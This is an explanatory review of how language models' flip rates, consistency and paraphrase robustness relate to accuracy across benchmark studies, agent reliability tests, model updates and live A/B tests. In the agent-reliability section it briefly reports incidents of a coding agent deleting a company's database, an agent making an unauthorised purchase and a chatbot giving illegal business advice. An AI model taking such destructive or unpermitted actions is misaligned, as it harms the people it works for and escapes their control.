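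High accuracy limits how many questions can flip, which accounts for some of the correlation between flip rate and accuracy. To measure this effect, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by the highest rate possible at that accuracy, shuffled the results among the pairs, and recalculated the correlation. On four-option benchmarks with accuracy above 75%, the correlation was typically −0.95 in the shuffled data and −0.94 in the real data. The limit alone could therefore explain the correlation there, and also on two-option benchmarks. At 75% or below, where the limit has no effect on four-option questions, the shuffled correlations centred on zero, while the real one was −0.88.

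The limit matters most for strong models. Among four-option pairs above 75% accuracy, the share of possible flips that occurred had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). A model with 95% accuracy flips less than one with 80% largely because fewer flips are possible at higher accuracy.

The figure of −0.95 also mixes differences between models with differences between benchmarks. If every model is accurate and rarely flips on easy questions, but is inaccurate and often flips on hard ones, pooling the results produces a strong correlation even if no model flips less than another. A separate analysis by Ok and colleagues removes this effect by comparing the models' flip rates on each of six benchmarks with their average accuracy on the other five. The correlation averaged −0.89, so across this wide range of models, the more accurate ones flip less on the same questions.

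Uncertainty probably links accuracy and flip rates. Within a typical pair, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap between the two most probable options than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. A model with wide gaps tends to be both accurate and stable. But a model can also be confident in a mistake, since questions it always got wrong in the same way also tended to have wider gaps than flipping ones, though less often (70%) than questions it always got right (88%).

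### How much of the agreement comes from the benchmarks?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make the strongest claim that flip rates and accuracy rank models similarly. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers matched.

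Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 model-dataset pairs. On average, each extra point of accuracy came with 1.05 extra points of consistency. The paper concludes that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately.

To check whether high accuracy could produce this consistency by chance, the paper calculates a baseline, the strict accuracy expected over 24 configurations if errors were independent. On the IMDB film reviews, the models were consistent on 81–94% of questions, compared with a baseline of 33–54%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, their consistency exceeded the baseline by 62.9 points on average.

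Strict accuracy usually exceeds this baseline simply because errors cluster on hard questions, so beating it is weak evidence that a model has a separate ability to resist perturbations.

The 92.4% is also of little use for ranking models. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on the science questions, while the nine models usually differed much less on any one dataset. In the published accuracies, about 87% of the variation is between datasets. The regression is therefore good evidence that models are steadier on tasks where their accuracy is high, but much weaker evidence that the most accurate model on a given task is also the steadiest.

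Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91, again across datasets. ToRR's robustness score is one minus the average range of a model's scores on the same question. Across 14 models with published scores on two of ToRR's datasets, the rank correlation between performance and robustness is about 0.93 on WikiTableQuestions but only 0.38 on FinQA, a set of financial questions.

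Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of the low correlation on FinQA. It scored 4%, the worst result by far, but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. A question that a model fails every time has a range of zero, so it counts as perfectly stable. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rises to about 0.74.

### Weak models that keep the same answer

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed in their original order.

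The models' accuracy rankings were almost identical before and after paraphrasing, even though most models lost accuracy, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so no more than about 5% of pairs switched order. But both rankings are based on accuracy, so their similarity doesn't show that ranking the models by flip rate would give the same order.

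By contrast, consistency, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer to all six wordings, formed a U when plotted against accuracy, with high values for both the weakest and the strongest models. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.79 for models with at least 16 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller ones. Each point in the plot is one model on one benchmark, so these correlations reflect differences between benchmarks as well as between models.

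Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand too little of the question to react to its wording. They add that this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. A simpler explanation may be that the weakest models each chose the same option number every time. The six weakest all scored 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA, to the nearest percentage point. Choosing the same option number every time would explain why such different models got identical scores. It would also make their consistency perfect, and since all six are small, they would lower the correlation for small models.

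This would also explain why Ok and colleagues found no such U, since reordering the options flips every answer such a model gives. The same model can have the best flip rate in one test and the worst in the other.

A weak model can also look consistent when the tester only reruns the question. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models with different prompts, option orders and random seeds. It defines the consistency rate as the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. With the prompt fixed and the temperature at 0.7, Qwen2 7B, the smallest model and one of the least accurate, had a consistency rate of 92.5% on MMLU-Pro. The rate for Llama-3.1 405B, which was far more accurate, was 83.3%.

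### GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini

The choice of flip rate can determine which of two models looks steadier. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was far more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, but its original answer's label differed from its most common label across the wordings twice as often as GPT-4.1-mini's did. The table splits these mismatches by type, using the published flip and recovery rates.

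| | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 38.3 | 15.7 |
| Mismatch rate, out of all questions | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| – from right to wrong or not attempted | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| – from wrong or not attempted to right | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| – between wrong and not attempted | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Conditional flip rate | 11.3 | 16.6 |
| Recovery rate | 7.2 | 2.4 |

When questions were reworded, GPT-4.1 lost more right answers than GPT-4.1-mini because it started with more than twice as many, but it lost a smaller share of them. It also gained more right answers from rewording, and those gains raise the mismatch rate too.

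GPT-4.1-mini's low mismatch rate is partly a result of how answers are labelled. The model answered 79.9% of the original questions wrongly, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. If it named one wrong person for the original question and a different wrong person for a paraphrase, both answers would be labelled "wrong" and there would be no mismatch. The mismatch rate therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1-mini repeated its answers more often.

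On each of the other three datasets, the more accurate model also had fewer mismatches. GPT-4.1 did better on both measures on TruthfulQA, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better on both measures on the two mathematics sets.

All 13 models together show the same pattern. These rank correlations compare clean accuracy with the mismatch rate when models answer without step-by-step reasoning. Each correlation uses a single dataset, so differences between datasets don't affect it.

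| Dataset | Range of clean accuracy (%) | Correlation with mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.7–94.9 | −0.95 |
| TruthfulQA | 16.9–76.3 | −0.94 |
| MATH-500 | 30.0–95.9 | −0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 0.0–38.3 | +0.24 |

On SimpleQA, ten of the 13 models scored below 10%. The two models with the lowest mismatch rates were steady because they almost never attempted an answer. Qwen2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of 1.8% and declined to answer 97.1% of the original questions, while Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 2.6% and declined 95.9%.

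Switching to the conditional flip rate changes the SimpleQA correlation from +0.24 to about −0.47. The second figure excludes Qwen3 0.6B, which had no right answers to flip. It is imprecise because two of the remaining 12 models had ten or fewer right answers.

### Models with similar accuracy

Accuracy and mismatch rate can correlate strongly across a wide range of models and still often rank models with similar scores differently. On GSM8K, the correlation is −0.95 across all 13 models but only about −0.52 among the six that scored between 93.2% and 94.9%. With only six models, a correlation of −0.52 could easily be due to chance.

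The regression by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often close models would swap places. The accuracies in their study have a standard deviation of about 18.6 points. With a slope of 1.05 and 92.4% of the variance explained, consistency typically differs from the regression line by

s = 1.05 × 18.6 × √(0.076/0.924) ≈ 5.6 points

Suppose these deviations are independent and normally distributed. For two models whose accuracies are g points apart, the chance that the less accurate one is more consistent is then

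P(reversal) = Φ(−1.05g/(s√2))

The chance that flip rate and accuracy rank two models differently is about 45% when their accuracies are 1 point apart, 25% at 5 points and less than 1% at 20 points. Accuracy is therefore a good guide to which model has the lower flip rate when the gap is large, but little better than a coin toss when the gap is 1 point.

Some models are steadier than others of similar accuracy, so the real deviations are not fully independent. On BoolQ, the accuracies of OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, a 22-point gap is too large to plausibly be sampling error. On MMLU, their accuracies were 6 points apart and their consistency differed by 40%.

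Two models can have the same accuracy and different consistency if one spreads its errors over more questions. At 94% accuracy, each gpt-oss model got about 144 of its 2,400 BoolQ answers wrong, but the smaller model gave conflicting answers to 44 questions and the larger model to only 22. Some of the conflicts may be random, since some configurations used temperatures of 0.2 or 0.6. The study doesn't report how often answers change when the same configuration is rerun.

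Models with similar consistency can also differ in accuracy. In the study by Nalbandyan and colleagues, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had consistency rates of 72.0% and 70.8% on MMLU-Pro across different prompts, but the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate. When the experimenters reordered the options, both models had a consistency rate of 76%, and the newer one was 9.6 points more accurate.

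Methods that reduce flips can also change the two measures by very different amounts. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, then combines the probabilities. It cut the number of questions with flipped answers by about a third but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points. Much of the apparent gain in stability came from consistent errors, as the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer under every order rose by 6.2 points.

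Accuracy comparisons between close models also depend on the order of the options. Ok and colleagues compared every pair of models on each benchmark with more than two options, and found that reordering the options changed which model was more accurate in 15.4% of the pairs. Nalbandyan and colleagues report that on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B led Llama-3.1 70B by 70.5% to 69.5% under one arrangement of the options and by 75% to 63% under another.

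## Which measure says most about reliability in deployment?

When two models have similar accuracy, flip rates often rank them differently than accuracy does. Which ranking to follow when choosing one to deploy depends on what "reliable" means for the product.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

| What users need | Measure that matches it |
|---|---|
| A right answer to a request they make once | Perturbed accuracy, if the perturbations resemble real requests |
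| Success every time on the same task | Strict accuracy over repeated runs |
| An update that doesn't break what worked | The share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong |
| Warning of likely failures | How well some signal, such as the model's stated confidence, separates right answers from wrong ones |

If people make each request only once, the expected share of failures depends on the model's accuracy on the wordings they use, not on its flip rate. In the running example, if 30% of real requests contain the perturbation, the model correctly answers 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 77% = 79.1% of requests.

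The real mix of requests is hard to know, and it can depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts, while in deployment the user and the model together shape the prompts. People who get poor answers to terse questions may learn to write longer ones, in which case perturbed accuracy would understate how well the model serves them. If people came to trust the model and began sending it harder questions, perturbed accuracy would overstate how well it serves them.

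Researchers sometimes conflate the first two meanings. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) asks what percentage of flight bookings would succeed if an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) ran 1,000 times with varied phrasings and occasional technical faults. That percentage is average accuracy under perturbation. The paper also cites a finding from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, that agents with a 60% success rate on single runs may succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks. The 25% figure matters to someone who depends on the same task working every time.

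### Two agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of runs. The steady agent always fails the same 10% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing each task on each run, independently of its other runs.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all of eight runs | 90% | 43% |
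| Success on at least one of eight runs | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Tasks with different results on two runs | 0% | 18% |
| Conditional flip rate on a rerun | 0% | 10% |

A customer who makes one request has the same chance of success with either agent. But if a company runs the same eight tasks every night, the steady agent always fails on the same tasks, while the tasks the erratic agent fails on change from night to night.

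The steady agent is easier to manage if the operator can recognize the tasks it fails, because sending that tenth of tasks to a person would remove all the errors. But if the operator can't tell which new tasks the agent will fail, one in ten still fails.

The erratic agent has an advantage when the operator can run a task twice before acting. Both runs are right on 81% of tasks, the results differ on 18%, and both are wrong on 1%. If the operator sends every disagreement to a person, 1 in 82 of the remaining results (1.2%) is wrong, even if the wrong runs always agree. This check catches none of the steady agent's errors. It also doesn't help with actions such as issuing a refund, unless the agent can propose the action twice before carrying it out.

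### Fifteen models on two agent benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the broadest attempt to measure these properties separately. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

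Each model attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero where the model allowed it, so most of the variation between runs came from the computing itself, although reasoning models kept their default settings. The experimenters also tried several changes:

- GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitate real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Software tools failed at random with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out.
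- The tools changed their naming conventions and their date and response formats.

After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model checked the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

The study calculates twelve measures from these runs. For "outcome consistency", let p̂ₜ be the share of the K runs of task t that succeed. With T tasks, the score is

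outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With many runs, the steady agent above scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.8², or 0.64. The score gives the same information as a flip rate, because it equals one minus twice the share of tasks whose result differs between two runs (1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64).

Using five runs makes erratic agents look a little better than they are, because a few runs often agree by luck. The expected score of the erratic agent is then about 0.71. Counting disagreements over all pairs of separate runs would remove this bias.

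Accuracy sets a minimum for this consistency measure, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. Over many runs, an agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, while one with 60% accuracy can score as low as 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that some models are more consistent on harder tasks because they reliably fail them.

"Prompt robustness" compares accuracy on the rewritten tasks with accuracy on the originals:

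prompt robustness = min(rewritten accuracy / original accuracy, 1)

This is one minus the performance drop rate, capped at 1, so it misses flips that offset each other. Models P and Q from the section on arithmetic would both score 0.975, although Q lost six times as many right answers. The cap also hides any improvement, so a model that rises from 40% to 50% looks perfectly robust. It can also make random variation look like fragility. If rewording has no real effect, the ratio will vary randomly around 1, but the cap lowers every result above 1 to 1, so the average comes out too low.

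The overall reliability score is the average of three parts: consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the model's confidence ratings. Consistency covers whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness covers prompt changes, tool faults and format changes. Outcome consistency and prompt robustness, the two measures closest to this topic, therefore make up only two-ninths of the score. Rule violations count separately because averaging could hide rare but serious harm.

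Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual measures moved in different ways:

- Outcome consistency stayed low across all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy from it, while on GAIA several lost a lot.
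- Newer models were better at estimating their average success rate. On GAIA, they had not become better at telling which particular tasks they would fail.
- On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that helped much in choosing which results to trust.

The τ-bench results rest on few tasks, and each benchmark used only one way of connecting the models to their tools. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made the confidence ratings look better for almost every model, but didn't reliably change consistency or robustness. A wrong answer key marks a right answer wrong every time, which lowers accuracy without making the results any less consistent.

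All of these results describe behavior on benchmarks, not failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues link their measures to three well-known incidents: a coding agent from Replit that deleted a company's database, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without permission, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. They conclude that systematic testing could have identified each weakness beforehand. This is a judgment in hindsight, because they didn't test those systems or check how many harmless systems their measures would also have flagged. They give no failure rate for real use because, they say, the field hasn't yet agreed on what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent should handle.

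### Do steady models do better on new data?

A flip rate would be more useful if it predicted how a model performs on unlabelled data. The main evidence comes from image classifiers. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested 150 models on eight image sets, including the standard ImageNet validation photographs and sets of sketches, artworks and blurred pictures. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its color, and compared the predictions before and after.

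Their measure, "effective invariance", also uses the model's confidence. If a model gives its chosen class a probability of p on the original image and p′ on the changed one, then

effective invariance = √(p × p′) if the class stays the same, and 0 if it changes

Models with higher scores were also more accurate on the same set of images. For rotation, the correlation was typically above 0.9. The relationship also held on images unlike the training data, and on two very hard sets the rank correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.86. The measure doesn't use labels, so a developer could use it to choose among models for a new set of unlabelled images.

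This is not quite evidence for a plain flip rate. Two models that never change their predictions would score 0.9 and 0.5 if those were their confidence levels, so confidence alone may explain some of the correlation. Deng and colleagues also tried a standard distance between the two sets of class probabilities, which doesn't take into account whether the predicted class changed. It correlated strongly with accuracy on the standard photographs (−0.86) but hardly at all on three other sets (between −0.30 and 0.13), so the strength of the correlation depends on the measure chosen. A flip rate would add information beyond accuracy only if it also predicted results on new data among models with the same accuracy on the old data, and these correlations don't test that.

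The closest evidence for language models is the strong link between accuracy and consistency that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, but they measured both on the same benchmark questions. Evidence on individual tasks is closer to what an operator needs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents took an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs when answering questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. Inconsistency predicted failure, so an operator could use it as a warning.

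The flip rate also gives a lower bound on the error rate in real traffic, where labels are usually missing. It can't exceed the sum of the error rates on the original and reworded requests, so the average of those two rates is at least half the flip rate, or 9.5% in the running example. The true average is 21.5%, because the model also repeats mistakes. An operator can therefore reword live requests to show that a model is unreliable, but a low flip rate doesn't show that it is reliable.

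### When an update breaks what worked

Developers often replace a model with a newer version, and users notice if something that used to work stops working. The usual measure of this is the negative flip rate, the share of answers that go from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of these flips by the number of questions the old model answered correctly, so their rate is the conditional flip rate with a model update in place of a perturbation. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by the total number of questions.

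Updates with small gains in accuracy tend to break more answers than updates with large gains. *MUSCLE* (2024) found this pattern across several families of language models, and arithmetic partly explains it. Suppose 20% of answers change between right and wrong. An update that gains 2 points repairs 11% and breaks 9%, while one that gains 10 points repairs 15% and breaks 5%. The paper also describes a small add-on, trained to keep the new model compatible with the old one, that cut negative flips by up to about 40% while mostly preserving the gain in accuracy.

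In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to see how much performance on individual questions changes when average accuracy rises slightly. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. By his criterion, it was better on 15.3% of questions and worse on 12.7%. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average would have been worse off. Llama 3.1 gained 1.6 points over Llama 3 but lost ground in physics, though the paper's counts of changed questions for that pair are inconsistent.

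The criterion counts a change of two right answers in ten as reliable, which is too lenient for uncertain questions. If a model always has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two right answers about half the time. But about 84% of the changes between the Qwen versions were shifts of at least four answers in ten, and the median shift was nine.

Single runs are a poor way to find these changes. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the repeated runs with one run per version at temperature zero. A quarter of the changes found in the single runs didn't meet his criterion in the repeated runs, and the single runs missed 42% of the questions that met it.

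A developer could keep the old model available and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested signals for choosing those requests on five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, low confidence from the new model picked out broken answers only 59–63% of the time, because its confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong and on ones that the update repaired. Among questions that the old model got right, a randomly chosen broken answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen preserved one 82–85% of the time, but an operator can't identify those questions without labels.

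No signal worked best for every task and update. On programming problems and harder mathematics, comparing the new answer's probability under each version often helped. Only one of three trials that sent 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net gain. It gained three of 164 programming problems (1.8 points), repairing five broken answers but losing two that the update had fixed.

### Errors that users have learned to expect

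An experiment with people gives a stronger reason to care about negative flips. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), participants played a game with an AI adviser and could raise their scores only by learning when to trust it. The adviser's mistakes followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares. The experimenters later updated the adviser to make it more accurate. A compatible update introduced no new kinds of mistake, for instance by limiting the failures to small blue squares. An incompatible update added mistakes on cases the adviser had previously gotten right.

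Compatible updates improved the joint performance of people and adviser. Incompatible updates made it worse, even though the adviser was now more accurate.

An update can make an adviser more accurate and still let more errors through. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to check exactly those 20 and corrects every error. An update reduces the mistakes to 10, but 6 of them are on cases the adviser used to get right, which the user no longer checks. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, while uncorrected errors rise from 0 to 6. The update looks like an improvement if judged by accuracy, but the number of negative flips, 6, equals the number of new uncorrected errors.

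Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule that people could learn. Language models' mistakes are harder to describe, so their users may have less precise habits for an update to disrupt. But people who work with one model every day still learn which tasks to check, and programs that depend on its output may have been tested only against its old behavior.

### Evidence from live products

No published study appears to have compared how well flip rates and perturbed accuracy predict a language model's failures in use. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) tests its measures on artificial records that imitate patterns its authors had seen in production, and the stress tests in *ReliabilityBench* are simulated, despite what the titles may suggest.

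The closest evidence comes from GitHub Copilot, which suggests edits to programmers as they type. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark scores for 20 candidate models at Microsoft with live results from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the candidate or the existing system. None of the reported correlations between a benchmark score and a live outcome was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

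One of the benchmark measures resembles a negative flip rate. It counts recorded cases in which a programmer had accepted an earlier suggestion but the candidate model suggests nothing. If these losses mattered, candidates with more of them should have left users with less accepted code. This happened only in the second phase of development, when the rank correlations were −0.26 after 30 seconds and −0.10 after five minutes. In the first phase, they were 0.35 and 0.41. Accuracy on a programming test was little better at predicting how much accepted code users were left with, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.36.

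These results don't rule out a useful relationship. Each correlation rests on only eight to ten experiments, so it would have to reach about 0.65 to 0.74 to be significant even without the correction. Also, none of the benchmarks perturbed its inputs. Live outcomes depend on more than the model, too. With the same model, stopping the editor from repeating ignored suggestions cut the number of suggestions that users dismissed by 22%.

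Outside robustness testing, the evidence on whether benchmark scores predict live results is mixed. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's ratings of proposed product strategies correlated at 0.74 with the strategies' results in A/B tests. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) found only a weak relationship between scores and outcomes across 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, even though both were precise. The paper's decision rule would have required a live test of every change.

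Companies may also lack the records needed for such a comparison. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of the deployed agents surveyed depend mainly on human evaluation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that incident reports rarely include the number of tasks a system handled without trouble. Without that number, no one can calculate a failure rate, because ten reported failures could come from a hundred tasks or a million.

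### A study that could settle the question

A company with many users could test the measures directly by following a long series of model changes.

1. Before the study, define a failure and how serious each kind is.
2. For each proposed change, calculate perturbed accuracy, conditional flip rate, strict accuracy over repeated runs and negative flips on a sample of real requests. Use rewordings that resemble what users write, and rerun unchanged requests to measure the noise floor.
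3. Assign users at random to the old or new version for long enough that they can adapt to it.
4. Have people grade a random sample of the results from each version, and record the total number of requests.

The analysis would ask whether flips predict failures once accuracy is known. Let ΔY be the change in failures per 1,000 requests, ΔA′ the change in perturbed accuracy and ΔF the change in the conditional flip rate. The model is

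ΔY = a + bΔA′ + cΔF + error

If c is clearly different from zero and including ΔF improves predictions for later changes not used to fit the model, then the flip rate contains useful information that perturbed accuracy lacks.

The result should depend on what counts as a failure. If failures are single wrong answers and the test requests match real traffic, c should be close to zero. If they are contradictory answers to the same customer, the flip rate is more likely to add information. If they are complaints after an update, the negative flip rate should replace the flip rate in the model. A study that recorded only one kind of failure could therefore favor one measure without showing that it is best in general.

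Such a study needs many more changes than the 20 at GitHub Copilot. With a test at the 5% level, it takes about 29 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Noise raises these numbers. In Schultzberg's example, imprecise benchmark scores and live results reduce the squared correlation from 0.6 to 0.24. The same amount of noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.32, which takes about 76 changes to detect.

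The company would also have to keep testing after it had an answer. If it released changes based on a good flip rate alone, it would no longer see how those changes compared with the old version, and the relationship between flip rates and live results could weaken without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of such changes to a live test.
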